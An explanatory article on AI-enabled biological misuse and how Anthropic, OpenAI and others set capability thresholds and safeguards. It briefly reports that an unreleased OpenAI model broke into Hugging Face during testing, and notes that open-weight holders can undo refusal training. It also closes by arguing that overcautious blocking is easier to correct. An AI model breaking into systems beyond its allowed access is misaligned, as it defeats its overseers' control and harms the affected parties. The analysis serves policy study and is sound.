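# Biosecurity risks from advanced AI and AI developers' safety commitments

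## Biological misuse of AI and how safety frameworks work

Biological misuse of AI means using an AI model to help cause disease on purpose. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, consider it one of the gravest harms their products could contribute to. Many of them publish a policy, called a safety framework, that sets out which abilities in a model would require stronger safeguards and what those safeguards are. For its post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic reviewed the frameworks published as of July 2025 and found that every one mentioned biology. This is a little surprising, since people use these models mostly for computer code, homework and office letters.

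### Deliberate harm and accidents

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) defines biosecurity risk as a scenario in which someone intentionally uses an organism or a toxin to cause harm. A toxin is a poison produced by a living thing, and it harms the people it reaches. A contagious pathogen can also spread from those people to others, so the worst case is an epidemic that keeps growing after the attacker has stopped. Anthropic says it singles out biology because of this spread and because laboratory materials and equipment have become cheaper and easier to get. It still classes biological risks among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and says its staff disagree about how large the risk is.

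A laboratory accident could also start an epidemic. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of robotic research facilities, explains that specialists use "safety" for preventing accidents and "security" for preventing deliberate release. The review adds that, whether a release is accidental or deliberate, a small quantity of a chemical can do only limited damage, whereas organisms copy themselves, so a small initial quantity may not limit the harm.

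AI developers' commitments on biology cover only severe security risks. In an issue brief on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, limits "misuse" to large-scale catastrophes such as the creation and use of a biological weapon. This definition excludes cases such as a student ruining an experiment by following a chatbot's bad advice.

Much of the biological knowledge involved is dual use, meaning that it can serve both medicine and weapons. Walsh points out that this knowledge is difficult to govern because measures against the risks would probably restrict the benefits as well.

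### Language models and biological models

This debate involves two kinds of AI. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous collections of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Specialised biological models learn from biological data, such as protein structures or genome sequences, and predict or design proteins and genomes. For example, a language model can explain why bread dough rises, while AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, cannot answer such questions but can predict a yeast protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence.

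The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose AI systems from biological models when it discusses weapons. It observes that general-purpose systems let novices find relevant information that is already on the internet and put it in context faster than they could by searching. The usual worry about biological models is that experts might use them to design something new. Safety frameworks deal mainly with language models, and safeguards have developed unevenly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated monitoring of users' prompts and the models' responses is common for language models but only proposed for biological models. The distinction is less clear when a language model operates a biological model on a user's behalf.

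### Knowing and doing

In this literature, a novice is a person without laboratory training in biology, but the exact definition varies between documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes several versions. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, refers to an individual with only introductory biology experience. A chemistry undergraduate is therefore a novice under OpenAI's definition, but a history teacher with no laboratory experience may fall below that level, so results for one group may not apply to the other.

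Novices lack, among other things, tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy says that having the recipe does not mean you can bake a soufflé, and that laboratory work is much like a trade that people have learned almost by apprenticeship. Anthropic's examples are the slight visual cues an experienced worker uses to judge how a reaction is going, and the parts of a procedure that nobody writes down. Such skill matters most in a wet lab, where people do physical biological work, such as growing baker's yeast in flasks, rather than computer work, such as comparing the genes of two yeast strains.

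Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the internet and other ordinary resources alone. Suppose forty people try to repair a bicycle's gears. Twelve of the twenty people with only the internet succeed, as do fifteen of the twenty who also have a chatbot. The measured uplift is 15 percentage points, from 60% to 75%, although chance could easily produce that gap in groups this small. Uplift is harder to measure in biology. Experts whose views the Federation of American Scientists (2026) collected attributed this difficulty to uncertain data, conditions that vary from place to place, and tacit knowledge.

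Marginal risk is the additional risk a model creates compared with what people could already do without it. For example, a chatbot that explains how to open a garden shed when the key is lost adds almost no risk if the public library has a book on locks. Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it also depends on how many people want to do harm and what other obstacles they face.

How much risk a model is judged to add depends on the baseline it is compared with. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) measured added risk against sources such as search engines and textbooks, and expressly excluded other companies' language models. Including them would have let each developer excuse a dangerous model by pointing to its rivals' dangerous models. The exclusion is easy to defend when rivals' models have safeguards, but more contestable when anyone can download a comparable model for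 free, because a user refused by one developer can use that model instead.

### The arithmetic of a chain of steps

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, treat biological risk as a chain of steps that must all succeed. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, which can be used to estimate how much help with one part of a task matters for the whole.

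Take an undertaking with four unnamed stages, and let one person's chances of getting through them be 80%, 50%, 50% and 10%. These numbers are invented. They describe no real activity and only illustrate the arithmetic. If the stages are independent of one another, the chance of completing the whole is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02,

or one in fifty.

Help that makes the easiest stage certain raises the overall chance of success only from 2% to 2.5%, and further help at that stage can't raise it any more. Doubling the chance at the hardest stage doubles the overall chance to 4%, with plenty of room for further gains. Modest help at every stage compounds. If each of the four chances rises by a quarter, the overall chance grows by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, to 4.9%.

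If *P* is the chance that one person succeeds in a single attempt, and *n* people each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ.

| Invented case | Chances at the four stages | One attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 80%, 50%, 50%, 10% | 2.0% | 18% | 45% |
| Easiest stage made certain | 100%, 50%, 50%, 10% | 2.5% | 22% | 53% |
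| Hardest stage doubled | 80%, 50%, 50%, 20% | 4.0% | 34% | 71% |
| Every stage raised by a quarter | 100%, 62.5%, 62.5%, 12.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 78% |

With these numbers, going from ten attempts to thirty without any help raises the risk from 18% to 45%, while improving every stage for the original ten raises it to only 39%. So a technology could significantly increase the risk by leading more people to try, even if it made each of them only slightly more capable.

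In Sandberg and Nelson's own, richer model, people differ in "power", which can be thought of as skill and resources combined. A few people have a great deal of power and most have little, and a person's chance of success at each step rises along an S-shaped curve as power increases. A long chain of steps puts weak actors at a particular disadvantage because their overall chance is the product of many small ones. The model therefore implies that if an event occurs, a powerful actor is the likely source, even though weak actors are far more numerous. If some steps are removed, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits people most. Much of the disagreement about AI and biology is over which step is hardest and whether a language model affects it.

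Walsh warns that chain models can oversimplify, and that a real attempt may not include every step in the model. The assumption that stages are independent is also doubtful. A person who is good at one stage is probably good at the next, so multiplying the average chances of success at each stage gives too low a figure for a group with mixed skills. Analysts nevertheless put real estimates into simple risk models. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% under one assumption about how many more science graduates would gain the necessary capability from AI, but every forecast is highly uncertain.

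### If a model can do this, then these safeguards

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve frameworks, describes them as policies on how companies identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Most are based on a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that under such a promise, a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain safeguards in place, and must wait if they are not ready.

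A developer begins by naming a dangerous capability. Karnofsky calls this a tripwire, but the usual term in frameworks is "capability threshold". His example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

Developers then test whether a model has reached the threshold. The ideal experiment would have people without expertise attempt the entire task of making a biological weapon, half of them with the model and half without, but nobody can run it because success would mean a real weapon. Developers use substitutes instead. Some are laboratory exercises with harmless material, but the cheapest and most common are written questions. Because these are easier than the real task, a model that fails them is very probably short of the threshold, provided the testers made a serious effort to get its best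 performance. A pass is harder to interpret, since the model may be dangerous or may only be good at written questions.

To deal with this, a framework can leave a buffer and require the safeguards once tests suggest that the threshold is near. Anthropic took this approach in May 2025, when it released the model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards on use and security, which it calls ASL-3 protections. It could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so.

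Safeguards are meant to stop users from getting dangerous help and to stop thieves from taking the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Both are easier for a hosted model, which runs on the computers of its developer or a partner. Users send their requests to those computers, where the company can monitor them and block some of them. With an open-weight model, users can download the weights, run them on their own computers and retrain them, all without the developer seeing what they do. Karnofsky notes that anyone who holds the weights may also be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

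Karnofsky thinks that conditional commitments appeal to people who disagree about when, or whether, AI will develop dangerous capabilities. People who expect these capabilities soon would also get safeguards soon, and people who think they will never arrive have agreed to little more than testing. Both groups will support the commitments only as long as they trust the tests.

### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

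The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined AI safety levels modelled on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions in laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms. Level 1 covered models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its own model, Claude 2, at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and the company promised to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the analogy is loose. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which apply to existing organisms, the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built, so Anthropic left level 4 undefined and promised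 to define it before training a level 3 model.

At the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive described the scheme to governments as an "if-then structure". He told them that policies like it were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it (Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*).

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had jointly agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework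 before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies choose their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments.

Four more companies have since joined. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, which follow the if-then pattern to different degrees. All twelve describe safeguards on the use of a model, nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions under which the company would halt development. Some of this is no longer voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

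## What AI developers commit to on biological risk

Anthropic and OpenAI have each set two levels of biological ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. At both companies, the lower level concerns help for people with basic technical training, and the higher level mainly concerns new kinds of weapons. The companies differ more in what they have promised to do if the safeguards are not good enough. OpenAI has promised not to release such a model to the public or, at the higher level, to stop developing it. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause in such a case, but since February 2026 it has promised to delay only in certain competitive situations.

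Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. It is the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth of 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fit the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still using the framework's levels that November, when it rated its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, "High" in biology and chemistry (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

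The wording in the table applies only to Anthropic and OpenAI, because the other companies that signed the Seoul commitments choose their own thresholds. But developers do borrow from one another. OpenAI credits Meta's framework for some of its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and says its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Whose abilities it concerns | Safeguards due | Who decides | If safeguards are not ready |
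|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel weapons (CB-1) | "significantly help" make or obtain, and use, weapons with catastrophic potential | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | ASL-3 protections, maintained or improved | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No automatic pause; Anthropic reports lapses and may choose to pause |
| Anthropic: novel weapons (CB-2) | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that new weapons need | Well-resourced teams | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses; advice to policymakers | Same | Same |
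| OpenAI: High | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Security controls, and protection against misuse before release | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | No release |
| OpenAI: Critical | Enable a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a known or new threat without human intervention | Experts, or the model alone | Safeguards during development as well as at release | Same | "halt further development" |

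### Help for people with basic training

Anthropic's non-novel weapons threshold (CB-1) covers both biological and chemical weapons. It concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. OpenAI's High level is similar but requires that background to be relevant, so a software engineer who has never studied biology fits Anthropic's description but may not fit OpenAI's. OpenAI uses "counterfactual" to describe help that the person could not have got without the model.

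Neither company puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningful". A model that enabled half of the people using it to succeed would cross the threshold, but it is unclear whether one that enabled only one in a thousand would. The difference matters because the number of capable people strongly affects the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

The companies also describe the harm differently. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and its examples are threats to human existence and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed five thousand people would meet OpenAI's definition, but it is less clear whether it would meet Anthropic's.

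OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Keeping that date fixed has a large effect on the result. Suppose 10% of beginners could brew a drinkable beer with the tools of 2021, 40% with a model that is already free to download, and 45% with a new model. The new model adds 35 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only five over what is available now.

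A fixed baseline date stops developers from justifying each model by comparing it with the last one. Anthropic's 2023 rule against counting rivals' models in the baseline had the same purpose. However, every good model eventually crosses the threshold, and the rating then no longer shows how much one more release would change. Both companies address that question separately in clauses on marginal risk.

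### New weapons and scarce experts

Anthropic's novel weapons threshold, CB-2, concerns AI that can replace a rare kind of specialist. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. At present, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to create a new weapon with consequences as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses the threshold if, with its help, the team could do the whole job without recruiting anyone. This threshold has a fixed baseline too, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic revised the wording in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern".

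An orchestra is a reasonable analogy. A town with money can hire good players but may fail to attract one of the few conductors who could make them excellent. In this analogy, CB-2 is about software that could do the conductor's job, while software that taught beginners to play the violin would be closer to CB-1.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The second is that, when connected to tools and equipment, it can carry out the full process of making a threat, known or new, without human intervention. A model that could run an automated laboratory by itself might therefore reach Critical at OpenAI without reaching CB-2 at Anthropic, because it had designed nothing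 new. CB-2 also requires that a model can replace an expert, whereas OpenAI's first criterion requires only that it can help one.

The chain of steps that Sandberg and Nelson describe shows why a framework needs two levels. CB-1 and High cover a large group of people who each have a small chance of success, so the most important factor is how many of them a model could bring within reach of succeeding. CB-2 covers a small group who could already complete most of the steps. Their hardest step may be the one that requires a specialist they lack, and a model that supplies that expertise could greatly raise their chances.

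### The safeguards each level calls for

At the non-novel threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic commits to keeping them at least as robust as its original classifiers. Trusted users can get exemptions. The company also looks for weaknesses itself, pays outsiders to find them, and has security controls against theft of the model's weights. It says it may change the details if the measures stay equally strong and it publishes the changes.

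At the novel threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. It also intends to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon, work out how governments could detect and respond to them early, and share the results with policymakers. This public-health work is sensible because a well-funded team can get help elsewhere if one company's model refuses.

OpenAI requires security controls against theft for a model rated High, and safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. OpenAI says it could support a decision to release such a model by showing that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from it, that monitoring would catch them before they did unacceptable harm, or that the people with access can be trusted. It can combine these claims. For example, a university laboratory might have fewer restrictions because OpenAI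 has checked who works there, while the general public gets a model that refuses more often.

OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gives no figure for the risk that may remain, but staff must write a report describing how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, how much risk is left and what the evidence does not cover. The framework applies to new models, but releasing an existing model's weights or letting customers retrain it can also require a new assessment.

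OpenAI's framework did not yet define adequate safeguards for Critical models. In April 2025 OpenAI had no such models and expected to update the framework before it built one. It committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also promised to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness.

### Anthropic's own plans and its advice to the industry

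Since its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company expects to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The distinction is easy to miss because both appear in the same table. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Under the recommendations, a developer at the non-novel threshold should be able to make a strong case that its model will not make individuals and fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using its products or by stealing the weights. Anthropic thinks this will probably require safeguards that are hard to circumvent reliably and precautions against opportunistic theft. It expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

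The recommended standard is much higher at the novel threshold. Even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to defeat the safeguards reliably or to cause catastrophic harm with stolen model weights. Anthropic says this would probably mean security roughly in line with SL4, the fourth level on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic itself commits only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 at this threshold. It says it expects to meet the recommended standard for the non-novel threshold, but does not say so for the novel one. Anthropic has launched ambitious security research projects, but its policy ties them to a separate threshold for AI that automates AI research.

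So for new weapons, Anthropic advises the industry to do more than Anthropic itself has promised. It argues that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company paused to build safeguards while others went ahead with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admits this had not happened when it wrote the policy, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

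The argument is stronger for some measures than for others. A classifier on Claude makes Claude less useful to an attacker whatever OpenAI or Google does, and a company can run one without leaving the market. As expected, classifiers remain among Anthropic's own plans. A long pause, or security good enough to resist a very capable thief, could cost far more. Whether a pause by one company would make the world less safe depends on how quickly others would catch up and how careful they would be, and the policy does not settle either question.

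Ideally, Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. If governments do this through national laws, it wants them to agree on common standards of evidence. Until then, auditors and standards bodies could do some of this work on a voluntary basis.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. It will delay as needed to meet the relevant standard if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a "highly capable" model, or that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. "Highly capable" here refers to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, regardless of their biological ability, so a model could reach CB-2 without triggering either promise.

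A third promise does apply to biology. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard, such as a biology classifier, that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

### Who decides

Executives make the final decision at both companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether the safeguards it describes are adequate. The company publishes these reports every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose biological, chemical and other risks it has already analysed. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors,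 receive each Risk Report after the executives approve it. At least 200 employees also receive the full text.

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company. The group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and can recommend release, more tests or stronger protection. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) confirms that the company's leadership makes the final decisions. A board committee oversees those decisions.

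The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team behind this process. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

These decisions involve a good deal of judgement. OpenAI sets scores on its automated tests in advance. A model that reaches them may have crossed a threshold, but the group then weighs all the evidence. Anthropic no longer specifies which tests will decide the matter, because it thinks the field is changing too fast. It recognises the drawback that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

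Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework gives an outside expert in biology a veto over a release. OpenAI will arrange independent tests of a model if it thinks the release warrants them and suitable testers are available. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times. The reviewers can publish their disagreements.

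### When safeguards are not ready

If a model reaches the lower threshold and its safeguards fail their tests, OpenAI's framework requires the company to keep the model internal until the safeguards improve. Anthropic's original policy would also have required the company to pause in this situation, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under version 3.4, Anthropic still plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but it does not automatically have to halt if they fall short. It must either keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or record noteworthy departures, usually in the next report. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even where the policy does not require one.

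In principle, an outsider could check OpenAI's rule more easily than Anthropic's, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. Anthropic's rule depends heavily on how candid the Risk Reports are and whether anyone acts on them.

Both companies' commitments cover the case where a rival releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards. In that case, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and share information to back that up.

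Anthropic's clause applies when industry-wide risk is high and the company justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own share of that risk is small. Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Executives' approval is enough in all other cases, but if this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both give explicit approval.

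OpenAI has had to apply its Critical rule in cybersecurity, though not in biology. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had critical cybersecurity abilities. Constantin reports that the company paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. The threshold was not the only reason for concern, because one of OpenAI's unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing.

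OpenAI later prepared Astra for release with a Critical rating in cybersecurity. In November it released the two GPT-6.2 models, also rated Critical in that field, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. These decisions show that OpenAI takes "halt" to mean stopping until it has safeguards it considers adequate. The framework uses the same words for biology, so a model rated Critical there could also eventually be released.

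That possibility might not be remote. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews the documents developers publish with new models, doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident that they don't".

### The first stronger safeguards, in 2025

In October 2024, well before it used its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic published a plan for them with several layers, from checks on who could use a model to classifiers that would scan requests and answers as they appeared. The policy it adopted that month also changed the burden of proof by requiring the company to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each threshold, instead of waiting for the model to fail a fixed test.

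Under that rule, a lack of good evidence was enough to require stronger safeguards. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out the danger.

On 14 May 2025, shortly before the release, Anthropic amended its policy so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or employees working under the control of a foreign state. Anthropic said it was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a general method of defeating the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights, and that the few employees capable of such a theft did not change the risk much. This reasoning fits a threshold about people with basic training, but it is less reassuring for CB-2, where the main concern could be a single well-funded team with a stolen model.

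In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. But within a few months, it announced that it expected upcoming models to reach the High capability level in biology. It also warned that the need for access to laboratories and sensitive materials was still a barrier, but not an absolute one.

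ChatGPT agent, launched on 17 July 2025, was the first release to receive the stronger safeguards. It could research a question in many steps, operate a web browser and run computer code. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. This wording leaves open whether a novice could have used the agent to create a biological threat. OpenAI's framework allows for this kind of caution, since it calls for work on safeguards to begin when a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

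In both cases the company acted before it had shown that its model met the threshold as written. That is reasonable when nobody can test the danger directly, but it means the date a company first applied stronger safeguards is poor evidence of when its models became dangerous. In May 2025, for example, Opus 4 may have been well short of CB-1 or already past it.

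## The case for strong precautions by AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stronger safeguards before anyone had shown that their models were dangerous. Supporters of this approach argue that a deliberate epidemic could do almost unlimited harm, that some of the practical obstacles to causing one have been weakening for years, and that AI may weaken others. In their view, developers should make considerable sacrifices to reduce the risk of such a large disaster, and should act before there is proof of danger because the first proof might be an actual epidemic.

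Prominent supporters of this view include Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security; SecureBio, an organisation that tests what AI models can do in biology; and Anthropic's biological risk researchers. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey have made a detailed case for part of this view in a paper for RAND.

### Severe harm and falling barriers

In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023, Inglesby named two main fears. AI might help someone bring back a dangerous virus that is extinct or exists only in laboratories, or it might help create something new that could start a pandemic. "We should start working to guard against these risks today," he wrote. An expert statement published by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the second possibility as potentially much worse than COVID-19 (*Statement on Biosecurity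 Risks at the Convergence of AI*, 2025).

The severity of an attack does not show that one is likely, so supporters also argue that the obstacles to an attack may be weakening. Anthropic calls the past cost and scarcity of laboratory materials a "passive" defence, one that nobody designed and that falling prices may have weakened. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of test questions on hazardous knowledge, responds to critics who consider materials the real bottleneck. It argues that laboratory automation, outsourcing and hobbyist laboratories may erode that bottleneck, so measuring what models know is worthwhile even if a lack of knowledge is not what holds people back today.

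If materials are easy to get, lack of knowledge limits attackers more, so AI's help in providing that knowledge matters more. Easy access to materials is equally a reason to control their supply, which AI developers can't do.

### How a language model could help

Developers have published broad categories of help that a model might give. For example, if someone who had never opened a bonnet wanted to restore an old car, a model could find the right manual and sort good advice from bad. It could also explain unfamiliar terms, suggest why the engine keeps stalling, plan the order of the work, and run the diagnostic software.

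Search engines already provide some of the help that AI could give someone trying to make a biological weapon, but Anthropic argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information and that a website can't help in real time when something goes wrong. The company expects people with bad intentions to turn to AI as they once turned from printed pamphlets to the internet, and notes that terrorist groups quickly adopted encrypted messaging and cryptocurrency.

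The categories probably don't add equal risk. Finding and explaining information overlaps heavily with what libraries and search engines offer. Troubleshooting is more worrying, because a beginner with a failed experiment would otherwise need help from an experienced colleague, which an attacker can't easily ask for. In Anthropic's trials, people wrote better plans with its models than with the internet alone, but written plans don't show what would happen in a laboratory.

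### Agents that operate biological software

Specialised biological models are hard for beginners to use, even when they are free to download. A user has to know which model suits the task, format the data correctly, write some code, interpret the output and often pass it on to another program.

An AI agent (a language model that can plan and carry out a series of actions with other software) could do much of this work for the user. That is the main concern in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026). An agent and a biological model may be able to do things together that neither can do alone, so a developer that tests them separately could miss the danger.

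The brief describes two kinds of risk. Agents might let less expert people use existing tools, which requires no advance in biology. They might also make greater harm possible by helping experts design things that would otherwise be impractical. These risks correspond fairly closely to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. As laboratories become more automated, agents might also do some of the planning and interpretation of experiments, so users would have less to learn.

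The brief describes its concerns as preliminary, and the evidence is mixed. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of SecureBio's work, reported that agents could use protein design software effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a computational task with many steps. When SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model beat every human expert score on written questions, and its results on tasks for agents were strong but less conclusive. OpenAI has released more capable models since then, so these results may understate what agents can do now.

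### Why tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessors have relied too heavily on the common objection that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't pass on. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, explains their reasoning clearly. Brent and McKelvey break tacit knowledge into separate abilities, such as choosing between alternatives or working out why something failed, rather than treating it as one thing that a person either has or lacks. They argue that people can put much of each ability into words. Knowledge that someone has put into words is no longer tacit, and a language model can pass it on.

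Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who built a bomb in 2011, having learned mostly from online sources. His notes show that, besides following instructions, he had to adapt to practical constraints and repeatedly solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory biology they are concerned about. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a biological task and judged the models' guidance accurate.

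Donoughe, a biologist who led SecureBio's AI group until 2026, reaches a similar conclusion in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, based on SecureBio's attempts to write down what experts know. He says scientists tend to overestimate both their own abilities and how hard it is to put their knowledge into a usable form. But he considers it an open empirical question how much expertise can never be written down.

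These arguments show that tacit knowledge isn't a reason to dismiss the risk, but not that the barrier is low. The Norwegian case was chosen because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how many people tried something similar and gave up. It also involved chemistry, and living material can fail in different ways. A beginner may not be able to follow written guidance even if it is accurate. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues the opposite, that assessors give tacit knowledge too little weight.

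The Norwegian case is also difficult to use as evidence about AI because the attacker succeeded with the internet of 2011. If a determined person could learn enough that way, the danger existed before language models, and AI may add less risk than the paper's title suggests. The best answer is probably that he was unusually persistent. A model that reduced the time and frustration involved could help people succeed who would otherwise have given up, but one case can't establish how many.

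Brent and McKelvey also objected in their June 2025 draft that common tests overlook the help AI could give people who are already skilled. This objection is strong for the same reason that a framework needs a second threshold for experts and well-funded teams.

### Acting before there is proof

Societies have usually learned to use new technologies by trying them, making mistakes and adjusting the rules. Donoughe says this works only when people can tolerate the mistakes. For engineered pathogens, he writes, "learning by doing is a price we should now be unwilling to pay". Steph Guerra similarly argues for building several layers of defence before AI's ability to help make biological weapons becomes undeniable, or an attack demonstrates it (Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*).

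Too much caution is also easier to correct than too little. If a classifier turns out to block too much, a company can relax it the next month, but it can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, or undo an epidemic. So when the two mistakes are about equally likely, it makes sense to risk being too cautious.

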